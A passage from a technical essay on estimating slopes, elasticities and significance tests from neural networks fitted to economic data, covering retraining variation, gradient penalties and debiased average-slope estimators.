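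The strongest interaction for early repayment, between the original interest rate and unemployment, has a similar weakness. The original rate and its gap to the national rate are separate inputs. Raising the original rate while holding the gap fixed means that the national rate has risen by the same amount, so the borrower has no more reason to refinance. National mortgage rates fell over most of this period, and unemployment was highest near the end, so the interaction could partly reflect differences between years.

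With 3.5 billion observations, these doubts are easy to check. One could count the loan-months near each plotted point and end the curve where there are none. One could also average the individual curves over actual borrowers with scores near 630, moving state and county unemployment together. If the two groups still diverged between 7% and 11%, observed loans would support the finding.

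## Why a good fit does not guarantee a good slope

Papers that read slopes from a network usually report its accuracy first, as a reason to trust the slopes. Wang and colleagues borrow a line from the economists Mullainathan and Spiess: "when predictive quality is (consistently) high, some structure must have been found". To get from there to a slope, one has to accept four claims:

1. The network predicts new cases well.
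2. Its output is therefore close to the regression function at the points of interest.
3. Its slopes are therefore close to those of the regression function.
4. Any other network that predicted as well would have much the same slopes.

A test sample can support the claim that a network predicts well. It gives weaker evidence that the network is close to the regression function, because test error is an average, and a network can be far off where observations are sparse without raising that average much. Even if the two functions are close, their slopes need not be. A researcher can train more networks to check whether they agree.

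### Close in height, far apart in slope

Take any smooth function $f$ and add a small, fast wave:

$$g(x) = f(x) + e\sin(x/e^2), \qquad g'(x) = f'(x) + \frac{1}{e}\cos(x/e^2).$$

With $e = 0.01$, the two functions differ by at most 0.01, but their slopes differ by as much as 100. Reducing $e$ brings the functions closer together but widens the maximum gap between their slopes, so at $e = 0.001$ the gaps are 0.001 and 1,000. No level of accuracy in the fit is therefore enough by itself to determine the slope.

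A test sample would rarely reveal the wave, because the wave adds only $e^2/2 = 0.00005$ to the mean squared error. If outcomes scatter around $f$ with a standard deviation of 1, a researcher needs about 320,000 test observations before the difference in error between $f$ and $g$ reaches two standard errors.

An accurate fit does limit the error in estimated changes over a distance. Over an interval of width 1, the average slope of $g$ differs from that of $f$ by at most 0.02. A good fit therefore supports a statement about a ten-dollar rise in price much better than one about the derivative at a single price, as long as the data cover both ends of the rise.

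To get from accuracy to the derivative, one also needs a limit on curvature. Let $d = g - f$ be the network's error, and suppose that $|d| \le \epsilon$ and $|d''| \le M$ everywhere. Comparing the error at $x+h$ with the error at $x-h$ gives

$$|d'(x)| \le \frac{\epsilon}{h} + \frac{hM}{2} \quad\text{for every } h>0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad |d'(x)| \le \sqrt{2\epsilon M}.$$

For the wave, $M = 1/\epsilon^3$, or one million, so the bound on the slope error is 141, which is useless. With $M = 1$, the same accuracy of 0.01 keeps the slope within 0.14 of the truth. Even then, the bound falls only with the square root of $\epsilon$, so halving it requires cutting $\epsilon$ to a quarter. Measures of fit also provide no information about $M$.

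Estimating a function's slopes also takes more data than estimating the function itself. In 1982 Charles Stone worked out the best accuracy that any method can guarantee for a function with a given smoothness. For a function of $d$ variables with bounded second derivatives, the error in the function shrinks like $n^{-2/(4+d)}$ and the error in its slopes like $n^{-1/(4+d)}$, where $n$ is the sample size. With one variable, halving the error takes about 6 times as much data for the function and 32 times as much for the slope. With five variables, it takes about 23 and 512 times as much. These are worst cases, and a function with a simple hidden structure can be easier to learn, but its slopes are still harder to estimate than the function itself.

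### Theorems about derivatives

Some theorems give conditions under which a neural network has weights that approximate a function's slopes as well as its values. Hornik (1991), in *Approximation Capabilities of Multilayer Feedforward Networks*, recounts that his 1990 paper with Stinchcombe and White was the first to deal with derivatives. For derivatives up to order $m$, they needed an activation function with a continuous derivative of order $m$ or higher whose absolute value has a finite, nonzero integral. The S-shaped activations meet this condition.

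Hornik then dropped the condition on the integral. If the activation is bounded, is not constant and has $m$ continuous derivatives, a network with one hidden layer can match any equally smooth target and its derivatives up to order $m$ as closely as desired everywhere on a closed and bounded region. If the inputs have unlimited range, as normally distributed ones do, the activation's derivatives must also be bounded, and the target and its derivatives must grow slowly enough for their averages over the data to be finite. The match then holds on average instead of at every point. *Weighted universal approximation of differentiable maps on infinite-dimensional manifolds* (2026) extends results of this type by using weights that control the functions and their derivatives far from the centre.

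Softplus is unbounded, but a theorem by Pinkus, which *Neural network guided adjoint computations in dual weighted residual error estimation* (2021) restates, covers any activation that has $m$ continuous derivatives and is not a polynomial. ReLU does not meet this condition even for $m=1$, but a ReLU network with enough linear pieces can still follow the slope of a smooth curve between the network's kinks.

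The target function must also be smooth. Hornik gives the example of a function that is 0 between −1 and 0, 1 between 0 and 1, and undefined at 0. Its slope is zero wherever it is defined, but any continuous approximation has errors close to one half or larger near 0. Economic data contain similar jumps. If a lender approves loans only above a credit score of 620, the approval rate jumps there, and a smooth network fits the jump with a steep slope that depends on the network's size and training.

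Training may not find good weights even if they exist. *On learning the derivatives of an unknown mapping with multilayer feedforward networks* addresses this second problem by proving that least squares recovers the derivatives in the limit where the sample and the network grow together. This is the strongest theoretical support for reading slopes from a network trained on squared error. Proofs of this kind generally have to restrict how wiggly the candidate functions may be, as $M$ does above, and they assume that the computer finds the best fit. An applied researcher has one sample, a network that may have more weights than observations, and an optimiser that stops somewhere short of the best fit. The training loss penalises prediction errors and perhaps large weights, but not errors in the slopes.

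*When are dynamical systems learned from time series data statistically accurate?* (2024) studies neural networks trained to reproduce chaotic systems, such as the Lorenz equations, a simple model of convection in the atmosphere. Networks trained on squared error failed to reproduce the systems' long-run statistics, and adding information about the true Jacobian, the matrix of the system's derivatives, during training helped. Economists working with survey data can't do this, because surveys record people's choices but not the derivatives of those choices.

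### A hundred networks from one survey

Wang and colleagues show how far slopes can vary in practice. Their data come from a July 2017 survey in Singapore, in which 2,073 people each chose between walking, public transport, ride hailing, an autonomous vehicle and driving for seven hypothetical trips. After dropping scenarios without a complete set of alternatives, they had 8,418 observations, each with 25 explanatory variables. They used 5,050 for training, 1,684 for validation and 1,684 for testing.

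They first trained 100 networks with randomly chosen settings, such as depth, width and penalties, and picked the one that predicted best, which had five hidden layers. They then trained a network with those settings another 100 times on the same data. Only the random elements of training differed, so any disagreement among these networks is retraining variation.

The five-layer networks were on average 5 to 8 percentage points more accurate than a multinomial logit at predicting choices. Wang and colleagues then plotted each network's probability of driving against the cost of driving, with the other variables at their means. Three networks with similar accuracies (60.2%, 59.5% and 58.6%) had quite different curves. In the first, the probability of driving drops from 96.6% to 7.8% as the cost rises from \$7 to \$9. In the third, it starts to rise steeply once the cost passes \$25.

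Accuracy gives no good reason to prefer one of these curves. With 1,684 test observations, an accuracy of 60% has a standard error of about 1.2 points, so the three networks are nearly tied. Accuracy is also coarse, since it records only whether the alternative with the highest predicted probability was chosen. A network that gives driving a probability of 0.5, the highest of the five alternatives, scores the same as one that gives it 0.97.

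The fall from 96.6% to 7.8% between \$7 and \$9 averages 44 points per dollar. The paper puts the curve's steepest slope at about 6.5 points per dollar and explains the gap as the difference between a derivative and a change over an interval. That can't be right, because the steepest slope on an interval is never smaller than the average slope. The plotted derivative may be in rescaled units.

The elasticities make the same point for the whole sample. The table gives five of them, averaged over the 100 networks.

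| choice and variable | average elasticity | standard deviation across networks |
|---|---|---|
| driving, cost of driving | −1.9 | 5.0 |
| driving, time in the car | −3.2 | 7.4 |
| public transport, fare | −4.3 | 9.6 |
| public transport, time on board | −1.6 | 9.0 |
| walking, walking time | −5.3 | 6.9 |

All 14 elasticities of an alternative with respect to its own cost or time are negative on average, as expected, but each has a standard deviation larger than its average in absolute value. If the elasticities followed a bell curve, about 35% of the networks would imply that people drive more when driving costs more. The true share is probably smaller, since a few extreme networks can inflate a standard deviation and most of the plotted curves slope downwards. Calculating an elasticity also involves dividing by the choice probability, so elasticities can be enormous for people who almost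 never choose an alternative. The standard deviations include no sampling error, because all 100 networks were trained on data from the same people.

The predicted market shares are far more stable. The networks' predicted share of driving averages 46.9%, with a standard deviation of 1.8 points, and the true share in the test data was 44.5%. Networks with similar predictions of how many people drive can therefore still differ in how many they predict would stop if driving became more expensive.

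Values of time, which are ratios of two slopes, vary most across the 100 networks, and some are negative. For one network, the median value of time was \$26.8 an hour in the training data and \$27.8 in the test data. Wang and colleagues find the median reassuring because it is close to the average US hourly wage of \$27.16 and inside a range of \$5.7 to \$70 that they derive from earlier research. But the respondents were in Singapore, and the range is so wide that almost any positive estimate would fall inside it. Both medians come from the same network, so their agreement is not evidence about the other networks.

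Five thousand training observations are few for a deep network, but more data may not solve the problem. In *Training Neural Networks Embedded in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, Oğuz and Bray (2026) had more than a million. They used a small network to represent a shop's cost of holding stock in a model of a manager who decides how much to order. In one experiment, they simulated the orders from a known cost function so they could measure each network's error directly. They called a training run inadequate if its error was at least 50% above that of the best run with the same network, optimiser and estimator. Between 80% and 86% of runs were inadequate, depending on the estimator. They calculated that a researcher needs at least 21 random starts to keep the chance of an inadequate estimate below 1%.

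That figure assumes that the researcher can recognise the best of the 21, which is easy in a simulation but harder when the true function is unknown. The networks in the simulation also had at most 93 parameters. Such small networks are often harder to train than large ones, so the failure rate may not apply to the networks with thousands of weights that economists more often use.

Retraining can also change which variables seem to matter. *Forecast-Necessary Causal Discovery for Nonlinear Political Panel Data* (2026), a study of democratization, looks for links between variables by checking which ones a network needs for its forecasts. Its main results use a single random seed, the number that fixes the random elements of training. An appendix repeats the analysis with five seeds, which gave between 59 and 84 links each. Of the 92 links that appeared at least once, 49 appeared with all five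 seeds. The main text uses the seed that gave 84 links, the most of the five.

### What tuning and averaging can repair

Wang and colleagues attribute the unreliable slopes to the choice of settings, randomness in training, and local irregularities such as sudden drops. They propose tuning the settings, averaging over networks, and averaging over people.

Tuning on validation data clearly helped in Singapore. Among the 100 networks with random settings, some had flat demand curves, and their average predicted share for driving was 80.4%. But the three conflicting networks above all had the tuned settings. Tuning by accuracy removes networks that predict badly but does not determine which of the accurate ones to use. It also tends to select too little smoothing for slopes, because the amount that predicts best leaves in small wiggles that distort the slopes but barely affect the fit.

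An ensemble averages the predictions of many networks. The derivative of an average is the average of the derivatives, so the ensemble's slopes are averages too, and their standard deviation across retrainings falls with the square root of the number of networks. For the cost of driving, a standard deviation of 5.0 across single networks becomes about 1.6 for an average of 10 and 0.5 for an average of 100. For values of time, averaging the time slopes and the cost slopes before dividing is again safer. Similarly, when Wang and colleagues estimate the welfare gain from cheaper driving, they average each person's marginal utility of money over all 100 networks, because the values from single networks can be unreasonable.

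Averaging can't remove errors that the networks share. In Singapore, the ensemble's probability of driving still rises slightly when driving costs more than \$25, where there are few observations. Above \$20, the ensemble also predicts that fewer people take public transport as driving becomes more expensive, which Wang and colleagues consider unlikely. Adding more networks would only estimate this pattern more precisely. An ensemble also leaves out the uncertainty from surveying these 2,073 people rather than others.

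The ensemble's average curve can also have a slope that none of its networks has. Suppose that every network has a sudden drop of 90 points, but at different costs spread evenly between \$5 and \$20. The average then declines by about 6 points per dollar across that range. The real ensemble falls mostly between \$5 and \$20. Its gentle slope may mean that commuters respond gradually or that the networks disagree about where they respond, and only the individual curves can show which.

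*DeepLogit* (2025), a study of route choice on public transport, offers a clearer case of shared errors. It computed elasticities for 1,000 randomly selected pairs of origins and destinations where travellers had not taken the fastest route. In two convolutional networks, a longer journey made a route more attractive on trips under 40 minutes. In four networks, one of them a transformer, a longer walk made a route more attractive when the walk was under 15 minutes. Chance in training is unlikely to explain why different architectures produce the same wrong sign. The pattern may be in the data, perhaps because routes with a longer walk have some advantage that the data omit. The slope could then describe the regression function accurately but misrepresent how people feel about walking.

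Averaging slopes over people makes them more reliable because local errors with opposite signs cancel. Integration by parts also turns an average slope into a weighted average of predictions, so it depends more on the predictions themselves than on their local shape. The averages are therefore the most trustworthy numbers in the Singapore study. However, economists often choose a network to learn how responses differ between people, and an average over everyone hides those differences. A compromise is to average within groups, such as low-income drivers with long commutes, and to check that each group's average is similar across retrainings.

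### Smoother networks and penalties on slopes

Changing the network can also make irregular slopes less likely. Replacing the ReLU with softplus or tanh removes the jumps in slope at the kinks, but it does not limit how steep the function can be. With large weights, a softplus unit is practically a ReLU, and a tanh unit is practically a step. Retrained networks can also still differ from one another. About half of Oğuz and Bray's runs used softplus, and 85% of all runs for one of their own estimators were inadequate, so roughly 70% or more of that estimator's softplus runs must have been inadequate.

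A gradient penalty acts on the slopes directly. The researcher adds their average squared size to the training loss:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(y_i - f(x_i)\big)^2 + \lambda\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big\|\nabla f(x_i)\big\|^2.$$

The fast wave from the start of this section shows why the penalty works. With $e=0.01$, the wave adds 0.00005 to the squared error but 5,000 to the average squared slope. Even with $\lambda = 0.000001$, the penalty on the wave is 0.005, a hundred times what the wave adds to the squared error, so minimising the combined loss strongly favours a network without the wave.

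The penalty also shrinks true slopes. If the truth is a straight line with slope $\beta$ and $x$ has variance 1, the penalised slope is $\beta/(1+\lambda)$. This reduction is negligible at $\lambda = 0.000001$ but reaches 9% at $\lambda = 0.1$. A tiny penalty is enough to remove the wave because the wave is so steep. Drops spread over a dollar or two, like the one in the Singapore network, need a much stronger penalty, which also flattens real differences between people.

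*Semi-Supervised Deep Sobolev Regression* (2024) analyses this kind of estimator for deep networks with the ReQU activation, $\max(0,z)^2$, which has a continuous first derivative. The paper proves that such networks can come as close as desired to a smooth target while their gradients stay bounded, and contrasts this with ReLU networks. It also derives the estimator's convergence rate. Since the penalty involves only the inputs, a researcher can also compute it on cases with no recorded outcome. *Deep Neural Networks for Choice Analysis: Enhancing Behavioral Regularity with Gradient Regularization* (Feng, Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) applies gradient penalties to travel-choice networks.

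Heredia and Roncel (2026) warn in *Integrable Elasticity via Neural Demand Potentials* that a model can fit demand closely through an irregular surface and still produce unstable elasticities. They model the demand for beer in weekly scanner data from the Dominick's supermarkets. Their network predicts the logarithm of sales from the logarithms of prices, so its derivatives are elasticities. The loss includes the squared second derivative of each product's demand with respect to its own price. This curvature penalty does not shrink the slope of a straight line, because a straight line has no curvature. A second penalty applies when a product's elasticity is outside the range from −5 to 0 for its own price, or from −1 to 1 for another product's price.

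They compared the network with log-log regressions, which assume constant elasticities, and fitted a separate regression for each store and pair of products. To measure stability, they refitted both models to resampled blocks of weeks and to five training periods of increasing length. The table gives median standard deviations of the elasticities.

| | network | log-log regressions |
|---|---|---|
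| own price, resampled weeks | 0.25 | 0.79 |
| own price, different periods | 0.26 | 0.60 |
| other products' prices, resampled weeks | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| other products' prices, different periods | 0.17 | 0.30 |

The network also predicted sales better in all five periods. This is encouraging, but much of the stability may come from the constraints. Heredia and Roncel started training from an own-price elasticity of −2, based on a first look at the same data, and chose the network's settings partly by how close its median elasticity stayed to −2. An estimator that always returned −2 would be perfectly stable. The regressions also faced a harder task, since each used data from one store and one pair of products, sometimes with only 30 observations. A fairer test of the penalties would compare the same network trained with and without them.

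Stability is weak evidence of accuracy, as the elasticities with respect to other products' prices show. The network estimated 91% of them to be positive, as one would expect if beers are substitutes, while the regressions estimated only 34% to be positive. The two methods agreed on the sign for 40% of the pairs, so for the other 60% at least one of them has the wrong sign. The network's 95% intervals for these elasticities also contained only 84% of its own estimates from the different periods. Heredia and Roncel therefore present their elasticities as reproducible features of the fitted demand surface, without claiming that they are the true responses to price. Networks that are monotone by construction rule out the wrong sign, but this constraint does not determine how steeply demand falls with price.

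## Standard errors and significance tests for sensitivities

Each coefficient in a regression table comes with a standard error, which estimates how much the coefficient would vary across samples of the same size. The spread among the 100 Singapore networks is something else, because all of them learned from the same respondents. The variance of a slope estimate $\hat\theta$ from one network contains both kinds of variation:

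$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\theta) = \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}\big(E[\hat\theta \mid \text{data}]\big)}_{\text{sampling}} + \underbrace{E\big[\mathrm{Var}(\hat\theta \mid \text{data})\big]}_{\text{retraining}}.$$

If sampling alone gives a standard deviation of 0.3 and retraining alone gives 0.4, a single network's estimate has a standard deviation of 0.5. Averaging ten networks reduces it to 0.33, but averaging more cannot bring it below 0.3 because all the networks are trained on the same sample.

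The bootstrap imitates new samples by drawing observations from the data with replacement. If a researcher trains one new network on each resample, the spread of the slopes includes both sampling variation and randomness from training. Training several networks per resample separates the two. The researcher has to split the data into training and validation sets before resampling. Otherwise copies of the same household end up in both sets, and networks that memorise the data get a misleadingly low validation error. The bootstrap also does not detect bias. If a penalty on large weights shrinks every network's slopes by a tenth, it shrinks the bootstrap networks' slopes too, and the confidence interval centres on the wrong value.

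### Testing whether a variable matters at all

The t-test in a regression table checks whether a coefficient could be zero. Horel and Giesecke (2019), in *Significance Tests for Neural Networks*, developed a counterpart for networks. Their null hypothesis is that the true regression function $f_0$ has a mean squared slope of zero in variable $j$:

$$H_0:\ \lambda_j = E\left[\left(\frac{\partial f_0}{\partial x_j}\right)^2\right] = 0.$$

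Because the slopes are squared, $\lambda_j$ is zero only if the slope is zero throughout the range of the data. In a linear regression $\lambda_j = \beta_j^2$, so the null is the usual $\beta_j = 0$. The test statistic $\hat\lambda_j$ is the average squared slope of the fitted network over the sample. It is positive even for an irrelevant variable, because fitted slopes are never exactly zero, so the researcher needs to know how large it can be by chance when the variable is irrelevant.

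Horel and Giesecke treat the network as a nonparametric estimator whose number of hidden units grows with the sample. The network can then approach any sufficiently smooth function, and the individual weights, which the data do not determine, play no part. The argument runs as follows:

1. In large samples, the error $\hat f - f_0$, multiplied by a rate $r_n$, behaves like a random function $h^*$. With $d$ variables, $r_n = (n/\log n)^{(d+1)/(2(2d+1))}$. For eight variables the exponent is about 0.26, compared with 0.5 for a regression coefficient.
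2. Under the null, $f_0$ has no slope in $x_j$, so the network's slope is pure error, roughly $\frac{1}{r_n}\,\partial h^*/\partial x_j$.
3. Squaring and averaging, $r_n^2\hat\lambda_j$ approaches $E[(\partial h^*/\partial x_j)^2]$.
4. Writing $h^*$ as a sum of waves with independent normal coefficients turns this into a mixture of chi-squares, since a squared standard normal variable is a chi-square:

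$$B^2\;\frac{\sum_i (\alpha_{ij}^2/d_i^4)\,\chi_i^2}{\sum_i \chi_i^2/d_i^2}.$$

The numbers $\alpha_{ij}$ and $d_i$ come from differentiating the waves, and $B$ is an upper bound on the overall size of $f_0$ and its derivatives. The researcher simulates this distribution and rejects the null if the statistic exceeds its 95th percentile.

The variance of the noise in the outcome no longer appears in the formula, so the scale of the distribution depends entirely on the unknown $B$. Horel and Giesecke estimate $B$ by adding columns of pure noise to the data, refitting the network, and choosing $B$ so that the distribution matches the largest statistic among those columns. In practice, the test compares a variable with others that are irrelevant by design, which is reasonable even if one doubts the theorem's conditions.

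They tested the method on 100,000 simulated observations with eight inputs spread evenly between −1 and 1:

$$y = 8 + x_1^2 + x_2x_3 + \cos x_4 + e^{x_5x_6} + 0.1x_7 + \varepsilon.$$

A network with 25 sigmoid units gave statistics close to the true mean squared slopes: 1.31 for $x_1$ (true value 1.33), 0.332 for $x_2$ (0.333) and 0.0101 for $x_7$ (0.01). The statistic for $x_8$, which does not enter the equation, was 0.000004. The t-test in a linear regression always detected $x_7$, but it rejected the null for the other six relevant variables only 5% to 10% of the time.

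The test performed less well on the irrelevant variable $x_8$. A test at the 5% level should reject a true null in 5% of datasets, but with the wave formula, cut off after a few terms, it did so in 35% of 250 datasets. Horel and Giesecke also approximated $h^*$ by drawing 500 networks with random weights, and this version never rejected the null. They call that "perfect power and size", but never rejecting a true null means that the threshold is too high, which would make the test miss weak variables. The simulation could not reveal this problem because it had no weak variables. Even the slope of $x_7$ is about 1,800 standard errors from zero, given so many observations and a noise standard deviation of only 0.01. They repeated the experiment with correlated inputs, but $x_8$ stayed independent of the rest, so they did not test an irrelevant variable that is correlated with a relevant one.

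They applied the test to 76,247 house sales in Merced County, California, from 1970 to 2017, with 68 variables, all rescaled to a standard deviation of 1. A network with 150 hidden units predicted the logarithm of the sale price. The test found 64 of the 68 variables significant. The previous sale price had the largest statistic (1.640), followed by land area (1.615), month of sale (1.340) and property tax (0.383). The floor area of the house came tenth, at 0.057.

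The figure for the month of sale is hard to believe. Its square root is 1.16, so a change of one standard deviation in the month typically changes the log price by 1.16, which more than triples the price. (If Horel and Giesecke also rescaled the outcome, the change is 1.16 standard deviations of the log price.) They point to the spring selling season, but seasonal swings are far smaller than that. A few very steep stretches of the fitted function could produce such an average. The low rank of floor area is easier to explain, because the network's inputs also include the assessed value and the tax bill, which already reflect the size of the house.

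The theorem does not cover this application well. It requires the inputs to have a strictly positive density over a whole box, so every combination of values must be possible. The Merced data include the assessed values of the land, the improvements and the whole property, and the last is normally the sum of the first two. The theorem also bounds $f_0$'s derivatives up to order $\lfloor d/2\rfloor + 2$, which is 36 for 68 variables. It assumes that training comes close enough to the best possible fit, so its limiting distribution does not account for variation from retraining. The proof covers only networks with one hidden layer of sigmoid units and bounded weights, because the known bounds on the complexity of deeper networks are too loose for it.

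Klyne and Shah (2023) explain in *Average Partial Effect Estimation Using Double Machine Learning* that, when the other variables are continuous, a test valid for every possible distribution can never detect a relevant variable more often than it falsely detects an irrelevant one. A useful test must therefore restrict the distributions it covers, usually by assuming smoothness.

### Shuffling instead of a formula

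*Permutation-based Hypothesis Testing for Neural Networks* (Mandel and Barnett, 2023) uses the same statistic but estimates its null distribution by retraining instead of relying on the limiting distribution. The method shuffles the values of $x_j$ among the observations, trains a new network on the shuffled data and computes its mean squared slope. After 500 repetitions, the p-value is the share of shuffled statistics that exceed the original one. Because each network is trained from scratch, the comparison includes the variation between training runs. The method works for any architecture with derivatives, but testing all 68 housing variables would require training 34,000 networks.

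In simulations with 500 observations and independent inputs, the test at the 5% level rejected a true null in 2.4% to 5.6% of datasets, across linear, smooth and jagged relationships and with one or two hidden layers. The test rejects true nulls too often when inputs are correlated. For an irrelevant variable in a network with eight inputs, the rejection rate was 5% with independent inputs, 9% when the average absolute correlation was 0.13, and 32% when it was 0.60.

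Suppose that in a linear regression the other inputs explain three-quarters of the variance of $x_1$. The estimated coefficient on $x_1$ then has twice the standard error it would have if $x_1$ were independent of them. Shuffling $x_1$ removes the correlation, so the shuffled coefficients vary only half as much as the real one, and the permutation test rejects a true null about 33% of the time. Drawing the replacement values of $x_1$ from its distribution given the other inputs would fix this, but it requires a model of that distribution.

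Mandel and Barnett also test whether a variable's slope is constant, which helps in deciding whether a linear term is enough. They fit a model that is linear in $x_j$ and has a smooth curve for each other variable, shuffle its residuals to create new outcomes, and retrain the network on those outcomes. With 500 observations, the test rejected linearity for 5% of linear relationships, 86% of sine waves, 94% of V-shaped relationships, and all quadratic and cubic ones.

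An ordinary bootstrap cannot replace shuffling in these tests because the resampled data have to satisfy the null. A mean squared slope is never negative, so an interval made from bootstrap percentiles never reaches zero, and every variable looks significant. Bootstrapping is more natural for a signed average, which can be positive or negative, but the network's bias still affects the results.

### The average slope as an average of predictions

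The signed average sensitivity, $\theta = E[\partial f/\partial x]$, is much easier to estimate than individual slopes. Let $z$ stand for the other variables, the controls, and let $p(x|z)$ be the density of $x$ given them. For fixed $z$, integration by parts gives

$$\int \frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\,p(x|z)\,dx = \Big[f\,p\Big]_{-\infty}^{\infty} - \int f\,\frac{\partial p}{\partial x}\,dx.$$

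If the density falls to zero at both ends faster than $f$ grows, the bracket vanishes. Multiplying and dividing the last integrand by $p$, and averaging over $z$, yields

$$E\left[\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right] = E\big[a(x,z)\,f(x,z)\big], \qquad a(x,z) = -\frac{\partial \log p(x|z)}{\partial x}.$$

The right side contains no derivative of $f$. The weight $a$ is positive where the density is falling, usually at high $x$, and negative where the density is rising. The formula therefore compares predictions at high $x$ with predictions at low $x$.

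This removes much of the problem from the previous section. Adding the wave $e\sin(x/e^2)$ with $e=0.01$ changes individual slopes by up to 100. If $x$ is standard normal, then $a = x$, and the average slope changes by at most $0.01 \times E|x|$, or 0.008. More generally, the error in the average slope is at most $\sqrt{E[a^2]}$ times the network's root mean squared error, so a good fit guarantees an accurate average slope as long as $E[a^2]$ is not too large.

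The guarantee fails if the density drops abruptly to zero at a boundary. When $x$ is uniform on $[0,1]$, the bracketed term does not vanish and the average slope is $f(1)-f(0)$. This difference depends on predictions at the two end points, and a low average error does little to ensure their accuracy.

If $x$ is normal with mean $m$ and variance $v$ and there are no controls, then $a = (x-m)/v$ and $E[af]$ is the covariance of $x$ and $f$ divided by the variance of $x$, which is the slope of an ordinary linear regression. For example, the average slope of $x^3$ for a standard normal $x$ is 3, and so is the regression coefficient. In this special case, linear regression recovers the average slope of any curve, so a network is not needed to estimate it.

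Klyne and Shah describe $\theta$ as the average slope of the partial dependence plot, as do Chernozhukov, Newey and colleagues (2021) in *RieszNet and ForestRiesz*. The two can differ. For $f = \tfrac12x_1^2x_2$ and standard normal inputs with correlation $\rho$, the average slope of $f$ in $x_1$ is $\theta = \rho$, but the partial dependence curve is flat. The accumulated local effects curve has an average slope of exactly $\theta$.

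### Correcting the plug-in estimate

The plug-in estimate of $\theta$ is the mean of the fitted slopes. Its bias is $E[a(\hat f - f)]$, the network's error weighted by $a$, and penalties and early stopping make this error systematic. Suppose the truth is $f = 2x$ with $x$ standard normal, and a penalty has shrunk the network to $\hat f = 1.8x$. The plug-in estimate is 1.8. But the residuals $y - \hat f$ still contain $0.2x$, and weighting them by $a = x$ gives an average of 0.2, exactly the missing part. The debiased estimate adds this term:

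$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n\left[\frac{\partial \hat f}{\partial x}(x_i,z_i) + \hat a(x_i,z_i)\,\big(y_i - \hat f(x_i,z_i)\big)\right].$$

The researcher has to estimate $a$ as well, and the remaining bias is

$$-E\big[(\hat a - a)(\hat f - f)\big].$$

Since it is a product of two errors, it is small if both are moderately small, and zero if either function is exactly right.

The corrections should be computed on observations that were not used to train the networks. A network that has fitted part of the noise leaves residuals that are too small, which makes the correction too small as well. The usual solution is cross-fitting, in which one divides the data into, say, five parts, trains $\hat f$ and $\hat a$ on four of them, computes the terms in the sum for the fifth, and repeats this until each part has been held out once. In one of the simulations by Chernozhukov and colleagues,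 which used random forests instead of networks, 95% intervals contained the true value 95% of the time with cross-fitting and 84% of the time without it.

The standard error is the standard deviation of the $n$ terms divided by $\sqrt n$. For a straight line with noise variance $\sigma^2$ and constant $v$, it equals $\sigma/\sqrt{nv}$, the standard error of an ordinary regression coefficient. The standard deviation of the fitted slopes divided by $\sqrt n$ is not a valid substitute, because it measures how slopes differ between observations and leaves out the uncertainty about the function. On a straight line all the slopes are equal, so it would be zero. *Theory*, part of the documentation of deep-inference, a software package for such corrections, reports that 95% intervals built this way contain the truth only 0% to 20% of the time.

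When $x$ is normal given the controls, $a = (x-m(z))/v(z)$. The researcher estimates $m$ by regressing $x$ on the controls, and $v$ by regressing the squared residuals on the controls. For example, if a household pays \$3.20 for a gallon of petrol when its controls predict \$3.00, and $v = 0.04$, then $a = 5$. If the network predicts that the household buys 40 gallons a month, with a slope of −6 gallons per dollar, but it buys 38, its term is $-6 + 5\times(-2) = -16$. Another household with the same slope pays \$2.90, so $a = -2.5$, and buys 4 gallons less than predicted. Its term is $-6 + (-2.5)\times(-4) = 4$. The two corrections cancel, so the terms average to −6. Single terms are far too noisy to interpret. If households facing unexpectedly high prices consistently bought less than the network predicted, the correction would make the average slope more negative.

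Few economic variables are exactly normal given the controls, and estimating $a$ without such an assumption is hard. Klyne and Shah cite a result that, with ten controls and mild smoothness, halving the lowest expected squared error in $a$ that any method can guarantee takes about 180 times as much data. They compromise by assuming $x = m(z) + \sigma(z)\,\eta$, where $\eta$ can have any smooth density but is independent of the controls. They prove that the error in $a$ is then at most of the order of the sum of the errors in $m$, in $\sigma$ and in the one-dimensional weight for $\eta$. They also smooth the fitted function by averaging its predictions over nearby values of $x$, which gives usable slopes even for decision trees, whose predictions are step functions.

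### How accurate the networks must be

The standard error shrinks like $n^{-1/2}$, so the bias must shrink faster. Since the bias is a product, it is enough that the root mean squared errors of $\hat f$ and $\hat a$ each shrink faster than $n^{-1/4}$. Farrell, Liang and Misra (2019), in *Deep Neural Networks for Estimation and Inference*, gave conditions under which deep ReLU networks achieve this. For a fully connected network whose depth grows like $\log n$ and whose width grows at a suitable rate, they proved that, with high probability and in large samples, the mean squared error $E[(\hat f - f)^2]$ is at most a constant multiple of

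$$(\log n)^8\; n^{-\beta/(\beta+d)},$$

where $d$ is the number of continuous inputs and $\beta$ is the number of bounded derivatives that $f$ has. The squared error must fall faster than $n^{-1/2}$, which requires $\beta > d$. With ten continuous inputs, the regression function therefore needs at least eleven bounded derivatives. Dummies and other discrete variables with few values do not count towards $d$, which helps with data full of industry codes. Stone's best possible rate would require only $\beta > d/2$, and Farrell and colleagues show that an elaborate special-purpose network attains it apart from logarithms.

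The bound is asymptotic. At a million observations, $(\log n)^8$ is about 1.3 billion, so the bound guarantees nothing about a real dataset. Like the theorems on derivatives, it also assumes that training finds the best fit.

Farrell and colleagues used their rates to obtain confidence intervals for the average effect of a binary treatment. In their application, the treatment was receiving a retailer's catalogue, and the data covered about 300,000 consumers and 150 covariates. For a treatment $T$ received with probability $\pi(z)$, the weight is $a = T/\pi - (1-T)/(1-\pi)$, and a second network estimates $\pi$. They avoided sample splitting by proving directly that the overfitting term vanishes, arguing that deep networks need too much data for splitting to be worthwhile.

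Their theorem does not cover the slopes of $\hat f$, and a good fit alone is not enough for an average slope. Klyne and Shah also require the fitted slopes to be reasonably accurate. The rates do carry over to the normal case, where $m$ and $v$ are regression functions that a network can estimate like any other.

The theory also suggests a check. Applied papers could easily repeat the whole procedure with twenty random seeds and report the spread of the estimates. If the conditions hold, changing the seed moves the debiased estimate by much less than its standard error, because the networks' errors enter only as products. If the estimates spread as widely as the Singapore elasticities did, the standard error from a single run is too small.

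### Learning the weight automatically

Chernozhukov and colleagues found a way to estimate $a$ without estimating any density. Expanding the mean squared error of a candidate function $\alpha$ gives

$$E[(\alpha - a)^2] = E[\alpha^2] - 2E[a\alpha] + E[a^2] = E[\alpha^2] - 2E\left[\frac{\partial\alpha}{\partial x}\right] + E[a^2].$$

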